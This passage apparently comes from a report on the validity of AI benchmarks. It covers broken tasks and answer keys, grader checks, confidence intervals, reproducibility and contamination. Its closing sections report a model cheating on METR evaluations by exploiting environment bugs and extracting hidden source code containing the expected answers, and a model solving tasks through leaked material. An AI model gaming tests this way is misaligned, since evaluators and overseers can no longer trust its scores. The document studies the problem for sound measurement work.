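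When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity and seven had problems with outcome validity. One of the ten was τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In some of its airline tasks, customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, so the right response is to leave the booking database unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

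Zhu and colleagues report that such faults can make estimates of an agent's performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that some of them had helped build, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%. The count of seven in ten does not show how many tasks are faulty, since a benchmark can fail a checklist item because of a handful of tasks or most of them. Finding out which requires checking the tasks one by one.

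### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from public software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and changes the code to fix it. The grader then runs tests that the model can't see. OpenAI created this version in 2024 with 93 software developers, who screened 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. Three developers reviewed each problem.

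This screening still left many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the problems faulty. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests demanded details of the solution that the description didn't require, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the description didn't mention.

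Tests can fail a correct solution if they check for something the task description leaves out. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never gives, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Another task comes from a code change that fixed three separate bugs. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. Some of the 362 problems outside the audit may have lenient tests, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find. METR (2026) checked the passes by asking the maintainers of three of the projects whether they would accept code that had passed the tests.

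Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier described the error rate as relatively low, at 5–10%. Its page about the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, gives that estimate but now also carries the label "Flawed", without explanation.

OpenAI was partly auditing its own work, and it benefits if people blame its models' failures on bad tests. But it also reported that its models had seen some of the tasks during training, which makes their scores look less impressive. It has also stopped publishing scores on the benchmark.

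OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which other researchers had built. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately.

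The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The engineers' views on the type of fault overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. They disagreed most about tests that check too little of the requested work. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

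Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so both counts leave out any faults there. Both could also be too high if the reviewers were too ready to call a task broken. The engineers formed their own opinions before they saw the automated analysis, which helps, but OpenAI does not report including tasks it believed to be sound, so it's hard to estimate how often the reviewers wrongly called a task broken.

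Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate OpenAI gives for SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests probably explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

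### Correcting FrontierMath

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished maths problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so checking the answers requires a lot of expert time.

A May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the set, and Epoch AI published the result in June. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12. That is 42% of the original 350, more than the AI-assisted review had flagged by May.

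Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. Scores rose across the board after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors had therefore made the models look weaker at maths than they were, with little effect on comparisons between them.

The audit's result is more credible because Epoch AI had little to gain from finding so many errors in its own benchmark, FrontierMath. But outsiders can't easily repeat the audit, because only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models Epoch AI compares, also has a stake in the benchmark, since it funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

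### When every model disagrees with the answer key

In a December 2026 preprint, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for wrong answer keys in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and picked out the 69 on which all 12 gave the same answer and it differed from the key.

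Yue and Vance reached a verdict on 63 of these questions, and the answer key was wrong on all of them. The models' answer was right on 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had found 34 of the 63 errors.

One question asks what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer key listed both as falling. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. That is the standard textbook answer, because imports are not part of domestic output.

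Unanimous disagreement with the key was therefore a very good sign of an error. But of the 85 original keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34, so this check would have missed the other 51 (60%). Adding the 29 new errors to the 85 gives at least 114 wrong keys, about 2% of the questions. That is negligible for a model that scores 50%, but for one that scores 95%, wrong keys could account for much of the remaining 5%.

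Agreement between models may be weaker evidence on other tests. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models that answer questions about images. When two of them got the same question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Models can agree on a wrong answer, so someone still has to work out the right one.

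### Checking a model that acts as grader

Exact matching is a poor way to mark an essay or a long explanation, so testers often use a language model as the grader. To validate it, they have people mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the model's verdicts, and then compare the two. Suppose the hypothetical developer does this with 200 answers:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
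| People judge correct (100) | 90 | 10 |
| People judge incorrect (100) | 5 | 95 |

The grader's verdicts match human verdicts on 92.5% of the answers. It rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of incorrect ones. The developer needs both error rates because overall agreement can be misleading when one verdict is rare. If only 15% of the answers in a sample were correct, a grader that failed every answer would still match the human verdicts 85% of the time.

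*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The grader in the table has a kappa of 0.85. The grader that fails everything has a kappa of 0.

The developer can also use the two error rates to correct a score. If the true success rate is *p*, the reported score will be 0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). A reported score of 15% corresponds to a true rate of about 11.8%, and a model exactly at the 20% threshold would score 22%. The correction holds only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new model's answers as it made on the sample. A new model might write more persuasive wrong answers, so the developer should include some of its answers in the check.

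At least two people should mark each answer in the sample. If they often disagree, the developer should rewrite the marking instructions before blaming the grader.

A small manual check of a grader can easily include too few wrong answers to show how often the grader misses mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used two language models to judge 980 factual answers, and they rated 95.5% and 96.6% as correct. A manual check of 50 answers was consistent with this. But if about 4% of the answers were wrong, a typical sample of 50 would include only about two wrong ones, far too few to estimate how often the judges miss one. A tester who wants to measure this should deliberately include more wrong answers.

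### What happens if auditors read only the failures

Many audits start with the tasks that models fail, because faults are common there and reviewers' time is expensive. Ansari and colleagues, a team based mainly at Yale, did this for four of the six physics benchmarks they audited. They had experts review the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Across all six benchmarks, the experts attributed the errors as follows:

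| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Grader rejected a right answer | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 |

The model was at fault in only 19 of 308 cases. This is strong evidence that we can learn little about a model's physics ability from a failure on these benchmarks, but weaker evidence about how high the scores should be.

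On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% when the researchers removed 86 faulty questions from the original 202. The model had originally answered about 95 questions correctly, which would be 82% of the remaining 116, so the removal alone could account for the entire rise. Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but the researchers removed only questions that this model had failed, so any point it earned by matching a wrong answer key would still count.

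The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter physics, is more convincing. The researchers kept 49 of its 50 questions, repaired 29 of those, and used the same grader before and after the repairs. The score rose from 61% to 87%. The repairs may have made some questions easier by adding missing information, although the researchers say they avoided simplifying the physics.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how selecting the images that models fail on affects the share of wrong labels. Guo, a researcher at Meta, used the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, which other researchers had relabelled from scratch. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, and for 61% of the images that a group of 66 image classifiers all got wrong.

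The share of wrong labels among the selected images is

θ = π*c*/*f*,

where π is the share of wrong labels overall, *f* is the share of all images that the classifiers unanimously fail, and *c* is the share of wrongly labelled images that they unanimously fail. Here *f* was 3.8%, so *c* comes to about 21%. Someone who inspected only the unanimous failures would find errors at more than five times the normal rate, but would miss nearly four fifths of them.

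The same effect causes trouble when designers make a test harder by keeping only the items that current models fail, as in ImageNet-Hard. Guo found that 32% of the images ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. In this case, correcting the answers changed the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point and moved the ten best models by at most two places.

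Reviewing a random sample of tasks avoids selection bias. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed a random 200 of the 1,534 development tasks in BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries, and found faults in 68. The estimated share of faulty tasks in the whole development set is therefore 34%, give or take about 6 percentage points. BIRD's team later revised the benchmark but changed only 21 of the 68 faulty tasks.

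Auditors can also combine the two approaches. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of medical questions in which a language model checked 107 questions that all 12 models had missed, 445 on which the leading models disagreed, and 60 drawn at random from those that every model had solved. The auditing model wasn't told which group a question came from. *BioEVAL* (2026) checked the 20 bioengineering questions that the fewest models had solved and 20 that every model had solved. This approach can still miss errors, because models that make the same mistake as the answer key will all appear to have solved the question.

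### An audit for a small team

The hypothetical developer could audit its 120 tasks with two or three people:

1. Run a known correct solution and an agent that does nothing on every task. The solution should pass. The inactive agent should fail, unless doing nothing is the right response. These runs are cheap, but one solution can't show that the grader would accept other correct ones.
2. Read all 18 successes to look for false passes, and a random third of the 102 failures (34 attempts) to look for broken tasks and rejected solutions.
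3. Have two people judge each attempt independently before they see the grader's verdict, and a third settle disagreements. At least one should not have written the tasks.
4. Investigate other suspicious tasks, such as those where several models give the same rejected answer, but leave them out of the estimate of the overall error rate.
5. Fix the faults and rescore every model, not just the newest one.

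The reviewers should also write down what they did not check. *MisleadQA* (2026) reports that members of its own research group found 149 of 150 sampled items sound. But they assumed that the underlying facts were correct, so the check provides no evidence about factual errors.

Errors flagged by software also need careful checking. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a collection of Taiwanese exam questions, used software to find repeated questions whose official answers differed. The software flagged 27 groups, but only 2 were real conflicts. Most of the others involved missing pictures or trivial differences in formatting.

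Rescoring every model matters because corrections based on only some models' answers favour those models. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, noticed this after reviewing the wrong answers of only some systems. It couldn't review all 18,866 distinct wrong answers, so it checked every unreviewed answer that had occurred at least six times. It then rescored all the systems with the longer list of accepted answers.

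Suppose the developer's reviewers find 4 false passes among the 18 successes, and 4 broken tasks among the 34 failures they read. The best estimate is then 12 broken tasks among all 102 failures, with a plausible range of about 5 to 25. Suppose also that the model had correctly solved 2 of the 4 broken tasks. That suggests about 6 wrongly rejected solutions among all 102 failures. Adding these to the 14 genuine successes gives 20, which is still below the cutoff of 24. But there could easily be 10 wrongly rejected solutions, which would bring the model to 24. The developer should read the other 68 failures before it releases the model without safeguards.

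## Would the same test give the same result again?

If an audit confirmed all 18 of the hypothetical developer's successes and found no faults in the other tasks, the developer would know that the model scored 15% on that occasion, but not whether repeating the test would give the same figure.

That depends on what changes between the two tests. The developer could rerun the same 120 tasks or write 120 new ones of the same kind, or another team could build and run its own version. A score that barely changes when the developer reruns the same tasks may change a lot with new tasks or another team's version.

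NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates *benchmark accuracy* (how well a model does on a fixed set of questions) from *generalized accuracy* (how well it would do on the population of similar questions). On GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA, the margins of error were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, because they also include the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. Some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The developer needs generalized accuracy, since attackers won't limit themselves to its 120 tasks.

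### The margin of error on 18 out of 120

Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported uncertainty or used statistical tests, although the basic calculation is short. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger population. If a model solves a share *s* of *n* independent items, the *standard error*, which is the typical distance between the observed score and the true rate, is

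SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*) = √(0.15 × 0.85 / 120) ≈ 3.3 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 9% to 21% and includes the 20% threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would solve 18 tasks or fewer about one time in ten. It would solve fewer than 24, and so be cleared under the developer's rule, almost half the time. To catch 90% of such models, the developer would have to lower the cutoff to 19 tasks. The model tested here solved 18, so it would still be cleared.

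The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the interval takes four times as many, or 480. If the model again solved 15%, the interval would run from about 12% to 18% and exclude the threshold.

This formula works badly for small tests. With no successes in 30 tasks on avoiding detection, it gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the model could never succeed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked the formula on simulated test results with known true rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the *Wilson interval*, an older formula that stays between 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval runs from about 10% to 22% for 18 out of 120, and from zero to 11% for 0 out of 30.

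### When tasks come in families

This all assumes that the tasks are independent. If the developer wrote its 120 tasks as 24 families of five, each built around one program, a model that solves one task in a family is more likely to solve the others. The error then grows by a factor of about √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of tasks in each family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. For families of five and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is √2.2, or 1.48.

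The standard error rises from 3.3 to 4.8 points, and the interval now runs from about 5.5% to 24.5%. The 120 tasks provide as much information as 55 independent ones. To match the precision of 480 independent tasks, the developer would need more than 1,050 tasks in such families.

Miller's version of the correction uses the actual results and works for families of different sizes. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it tripled the error of an Anthropic model's score. On RACE-H, another reading test, it increased the error by only 10%, so a designer can't guess the size of the correction from the format. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected intervals were too narrow when there was little data, which is a reason for caution with 24 families.

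### Running the same tasks again

Some models' answers vary much more from run to run than others', even when their average scores are the same:

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always solves | 12 | 0 |
| Tasks it sometimes solves | 12, half the time | 60, 30% of the time |
| Average score | 15% | 15% |
| Error from random answers | 1.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Error from the choice of tasks | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |
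| Total error after one run | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Total error after ten runs | 3.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Tasks solved at least once in ten runs | 24 | 58 |

The total error combines the error from random answers and the error from the choice of tasks: it is the square root of the sum of their squares. Averaging over ten runs nearly removes the error from random answers but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of tasks, so it helps much more with a model whose answers vary a lot between runs.

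NIST found a similar contrast in real data. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, their results varied less between runs of the same question but more from one question to the next.

The last row of the table matters for safety because an attacker who can try ten times and recognise a success would get the steady model to complete 24 tasks, which is the developer's cutoff, and the erratic one to complete 58. The developer should therefore fix the number of attempts along with the cutoff. For someone who wants to use an agent unsupervised, erratic behaviour is a fault even if the average is high. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency as separate from capability and argues that improving capability doesn't automatically make an agent more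 reliable.

Testers sometimes lower the temperature to make runs agree. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that setting. If a model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, lowering the temperature to zero makes it give its likelier answer every time, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. The random variation disappears, but the variance between questions triples. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, saw this kind of shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Randomness in the model's answers caused most of the noise at a temperature of 0.8, and the choice of questions caused most of it at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

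An error bar based only on reruns is too small for any claim that goes beyond the items tested. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for reporting error bars of this kind.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The developer can compare models more precisely than it can measure either one, because both face the same tasks. Suppose it trains a successor that solves 28 tasks:

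| | Successor solved | Successor failed |
|---|---|---|
| Older model solved | 15 | 3 |
| Older model failed | 13 | 89 |

The successor leads by 10 tasks, or 8.3 points. If the developer treated the scores as coming from unrelated tests, it would combine their standard errors as √(3.3² + 3.9²) = 5.1 points. The interval for the difference would run from −1.6 to 18.2 points, which includes zero, so the lead could be due to chance.

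A *paired* comparison uses only the tasks on which the models differ. If *b* tasks were solved only by the successor and *c* only by the older model, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(13 + 3 − 10² / 120) / 120 ≈ 3.2 points.

The interval now runs from 2.0 to 14.7 points, so the developer has good evidence that the successor is stronger on tasks like these. The result also fits a rule of thumb that Wang derived from comparing many pairs of models. For two models of similar strength, the error of the paired difference is about as large as the error of one model's score.

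Pairing works even better with repeated runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for an ordinary comparison of single runs to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures come from tests that mark answers as right or wrong and may not apply to other kinds of scoring.

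Finding no clear difference between two models is weak evidence that they are equally dangerous. For example, suppose a newer model solves 16 tasks, 10 of which the older model also solved. The newer model scores 1.7 points lower, but the interval for the difference runs from −7.8 to 4.4 points. A developer that clears the newer model because it seems weaker can't rule out that it is 4 points stronger.

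### How many tasks are enough?

*Power* is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. For a test that detects a true difference δ 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, Miller's formula for the number of independent items is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / δ²,

where *v* is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single item.

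To detect a difference of 3 points, Miller uses a variance of 1/9, calculates that 969 items are needed, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But the example assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which gives a variance of 1/12 and about 730 items. The example also leaves out random variation in the answers. If each model answers each item once, and this variation adds Miller's figure of 1/6 per model to the variance, the test needs about 3,600 items.

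The developer can also use the formula to work out how small a difference it can detect. With 120 tasks and a variance like the one in the table above, it has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 9 points, or 11 tasks. If a smaller increase in cyber ability would change its decision, it needs a larger suite or more runs.

### When another team builds the test

Repeating a test with the same software doesn't show whether someone else's setup would give the same result. Even for GPQA-Diamond, a simple test in which the model sees a question and four options, four public software libraries use four different prompts and three different default temperatures, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for the open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically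 significant, and scores varied about as much when the implementation stayed the same.

Switching the scaffold made a larger difference, changing results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On the developer's suite, 11 percentage points would be 13 tasks, more than twice the gap between 18 and the cutoff.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting services, and every model's score differed between services. Some services cut answers short or returned nothing, and one did not receive the setting for how long the model should reason. Newer models, which are the ones people want to test quickly, were affected more. Epoch AI counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer, so part of the difference reflects faulty connections rather than worse answers. It normally resolves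 such errors before reporting scores on its regular results pages.

The software interface between tester and model can also change the result. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. This is a company's claim about its own product, but a tester who used the standard interface could have badly underestimated the model.

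In a dangerous-capability test, a broken connection or a poor scaffold usually makes a model look weaker than it is, so the test is more likely to miss a danger than to report a false one.

### Error that more tasks won't remove

When a language model, often called the judge, marks the answers, the choice of judge is another source of error. Messing (2026) measured this error in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, using AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe answers. Three judges marked 141 answers from four AI models. Differences connected with the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the prompt alone accounted for less than 0.5%.

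The usual standard error ignores variation between judges and between prompts. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, it was 53–70% smaller than a standard error that included this variation. Adding test items makes the problem worse, because the reported error shrinks while the error from the judge stays the same.

For example, suppose that equally reasonable judges' scores for the hypothetical model typically differ from their average by 3 points. The total error with 120 tasks is √(3.3² + 3²), or 4.4 points. Quadrupling the tasks lowers it only to 3.4, so averaging over several judges would be better. For AILuminate, Messing estimates that using three judges and three prompts would cut the error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single judge and prompt.

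Three judges are too few to show how much all suitable judges would vary. How much each source contributes to the variation also differs between tests. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, which needs no judge, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompts for under 3%. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot to find out where the variation comes from before spending money on more items or more runs.

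### Choosing a setup without a right answer

Sometimes the setup even changes how models rank. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) studied *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not been further trained to follow instructions. Developers often train several small base models on different data and see which performs best to decide what data to buy or collect for a large model.

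The researchers compared six small Norwegian models that differed only in their training data. In one setup, they measured how likely each model was to continue a question with the text of each answer, and counted how often the right answer was the most likely. In the other, they listed the options by letter and used the probability that the model gave to the right one. They also averaged and adjusted the scores differently in the two setups. One ranking was largely the reverse of the other, with a rank correlation of −0.6, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The training data that ranked first in one setup ranked last in the other.

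No outside standard shows which ranking is right, so Qian and colleagues judge setups by three properties of the scores:

- *Monotonicity*: scores rise as a model trains on more data.
- *Non-randomness*: the best model's final score is far above chance, relative to how much scores fluctuate near the end of training.
- *Ranking consistency*: the order of the models stays similar from one point in training to the next.

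One study varied eight choices, including the number of solved examples in the prompt, across 26 small models and 80 tasks in four languages. Five solved examples generally worked better than none, and several prompts worked better than one. Other results depended on model size. For small models, scoring by the probability given to the right answer beat other scoring methods in 93% of comparisons, because it shows gradual progress before a model starts to answer correctly. For three larger models, this fell to 63%, and plain accuracy became more useful. Three models are too few to settle how the best setup changes with size.

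A setup can do well on all three properties and still measure the wrong thing, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. Scores on a spelling test would probably improve steadily with training, stay well above chance and rank models consistently, but they would be a poor guide to reasoning.

Small error bars also don't show that the tasks represent attacks or that the grader is right. If the 30 tasks on avoiding detection were broken, running them more times or adding tasks with the same fault would only narrow the interval around a meaningless score of zero.

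### What other teams need to repeat a result

A second team can repeat the developer's test only if it knows the choices that could move the score. It needs:

- the exact items, including which ones the developer left out (OpenAI once reported SWE-bench Verified results on 477 of the 500 problems because of technical difficulties);
- the full input to the model, the temperature and other settings, and any limits on time or length;
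- the scaffold, the tools and the computer environment;
- the version of the model and the service that hosted it;
- the grader, with its instructions if it is a language model;
- the number of runs and the treatment of failed requests;
- the model's answer and score on each item in each run.

Reporting templates can hold most of the settings, but the answers and scores need a shared data format. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes one and uses it for OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The format stores the original item separately from the input the model received, so a reader can see when two teams presented the same question differently. Every Eval Ever is another shared format for evaluation results.

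The total score is a poor substitute for item-level data. Suppose another team reruns the developer's suite and also reports 18 successes, but only 9 are on the same tasks. The totals match, although the model may be erratic or the setups may differ. With item-level data, the team can see this mismatch, make paired comparisons, account for related tasks and rescore old answers after fixing a grader.

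Scores for individual questions give a better estimate of run-to-run variation than total scores do. Wang simulated five runs of a 100-question test and estimated this variation separately from the five totals and from the individual answers. The estimate from the totals was less stable, with about 500 times the variance.

Testers produce this data every time they run a benchmark, so releasing it requires no new tests. But converting it to a common format takes work, and archives still have gaps. OpenEval covers between 11 and 252 models per dataset, and 11 is too few to say much about an individual item.

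### Publishing items or keeping them secret

The strongest reason to keep test items private is to prevent *contamination*, where a model has seen the items or answers in training. Publishing tests of dangerous abilities also carries a further risk, because a set of working attacks with solutions could help real attackers.

The position paper on item-level data accepts that legal or ethical reasons will sometimes prevent release. It argues that contamination is a manageable problem, and a smaller one than decisions based on poorly validated tests. That argument is more convincing for a general knowledge test than for a suite like the developer's, where a leak could ruin the test and do harm. But if the items stay secret, outsiders can't check the answer key.

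The developer could release the scores for each task, identifying the task by a code number and its family but withholding its content. Other researchers could then calculate error bars and compare models task by task, but they couldn't tell whether the tasks were sound or measured the right ability.

An evaluation team could write 160 tasks, publish a random 40 and keep the other 120 private as a *held-out set*. Readers could inspect the 40, and a model that did much better on them than on the private tasks would probably have seen them in training. But with only 40 public tasks, the comparison is rough. For a model that solves about half the tasks, the standard error of the gap is 9 percentage points, so only a gap of about 18 points or more would be hard to explain by chance. Private tasks can leak too, since testing a model through its developer's service means sending the tasks to that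 company.

Another compromise is for a trusted organisation to hold the items and run the test. NIST is trying this with its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme. Its road map (NIST, 2026) describes a closed environment where developers can volunteer models for testing on unseen data, with common metrics and scoring. The programme's first three tasks focus on image analysis, so it doesn't yet help with suites for cyber misuse.

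A trusted reviewer could instead examine the developer's private suite, much as METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report. The reviewer should see the tasks, the grader and every attempt, and should rerun some of the tasks with its own scaffold. If it reused the developer's scaffold, a fault there that hid the model's ability would produce the same low score again.

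## Does the score reflect ability, or something about the test?

A weak scaffold is only one reason a score can differ from a model's ability even when the tasks are sound, the grader is right and the results repeat. The model may have seen the tasks in training or may succeed by a route the designers didn't intend, and both usually make the score too high. The testers may fail to draw out the model's best performance, which makes the score too low. A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave differently, which can move the score either way.

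### Tasks the model has seen before

Suppose that 12 of the hypothetical developer's 120 tasks had leaked, with their solutions, into the model's training data. If the model passes all 12 from memory and solves 15% of the others, it gets about 28 successes, or 23.5%, and the developer adds safeguards it may not need. When a high score counts as safe, as in a test of refusals, contamination leads to the more dangerous mistake of releasing a model that has only memorised the right answers.

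Developers can be wrong about what they trained on. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. In November 2025, it corrected this to say that the training data had also included puzzles from the public test set. It then replaced a chart of scores on that set with scores on a semi-private set that the model had not trained on.

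Private items prevent a model from reciting answers, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that training on a benchmark's format can also raise scores. A model that has practised on hundreds of similar puzzles may do well on new ones without reasoning better about anything else. This matters only if someone uses the score to make claims about more than puzzles.

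A developer can search its training data for the test items, but a search for matching text misses translations and paraphrases, and outsiders usually can't search the data. Outsiders can instead compare scores on old items with scores on new ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, gives the example of LiveBench, which takes its questions from recent sources. A lower score on the new items may be a sign of contamination, or the new items may just be harder. To check, testers can run an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. If its score falls by as much, contamination is probably not the cause.

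### One model, three time horizons

When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

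METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three scoring rules:

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This gives an estimate of the longest task the model completes legitimately at least half the time, which is useful to a manager who wants to delegate work and can't use a faked result. But it underestimates the model's ability if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on.

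Leaving out the cheating attempts gives an estimate of what the model could do without cheating, which is closer to what a capability threshold requires. The estimate assumes the remaining attempts are representative. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, the estimated time horizon will be too long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this rule also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

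If cheating counts as success, the score estimates how often the model can get a grader to accept its work by any means. That is a poor measure of software ability, but it is more useful to a company deciding whether to accept any code that passes its automatic tests, because a model that can fool METR's graders may also fool the company's tests.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The choice of scoring rule changes how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 71 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so two teams using the same scoring rule could still get different time horizons.

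METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the company under review, had shared. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says this review was about confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

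### Closing the shortcut and running the task again

The hypothetical developer could face the same problem with its successor model, which solved 28 of the 120 tasks. Suppose the testers find that 9 of the 28 successes came from shortcuts. Counting these as failures gives 19 out of 120 (16%), and leaving them out gives 19 out of 111 (17%). Counting them as successes gives 23%, the only result above the cutoff. But if the model could have solved five of the nine tasks without the shortcuts, it would have reached 24 successes and should get the safeguards. The testers can check this by closing the shortcuts and running the nine tasks again.

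Anthropic checked how much leaked material had raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In a version with several agents working together, an improved detector flagged 11 solutions that the model had reached in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 problems, and the model still solved 8. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

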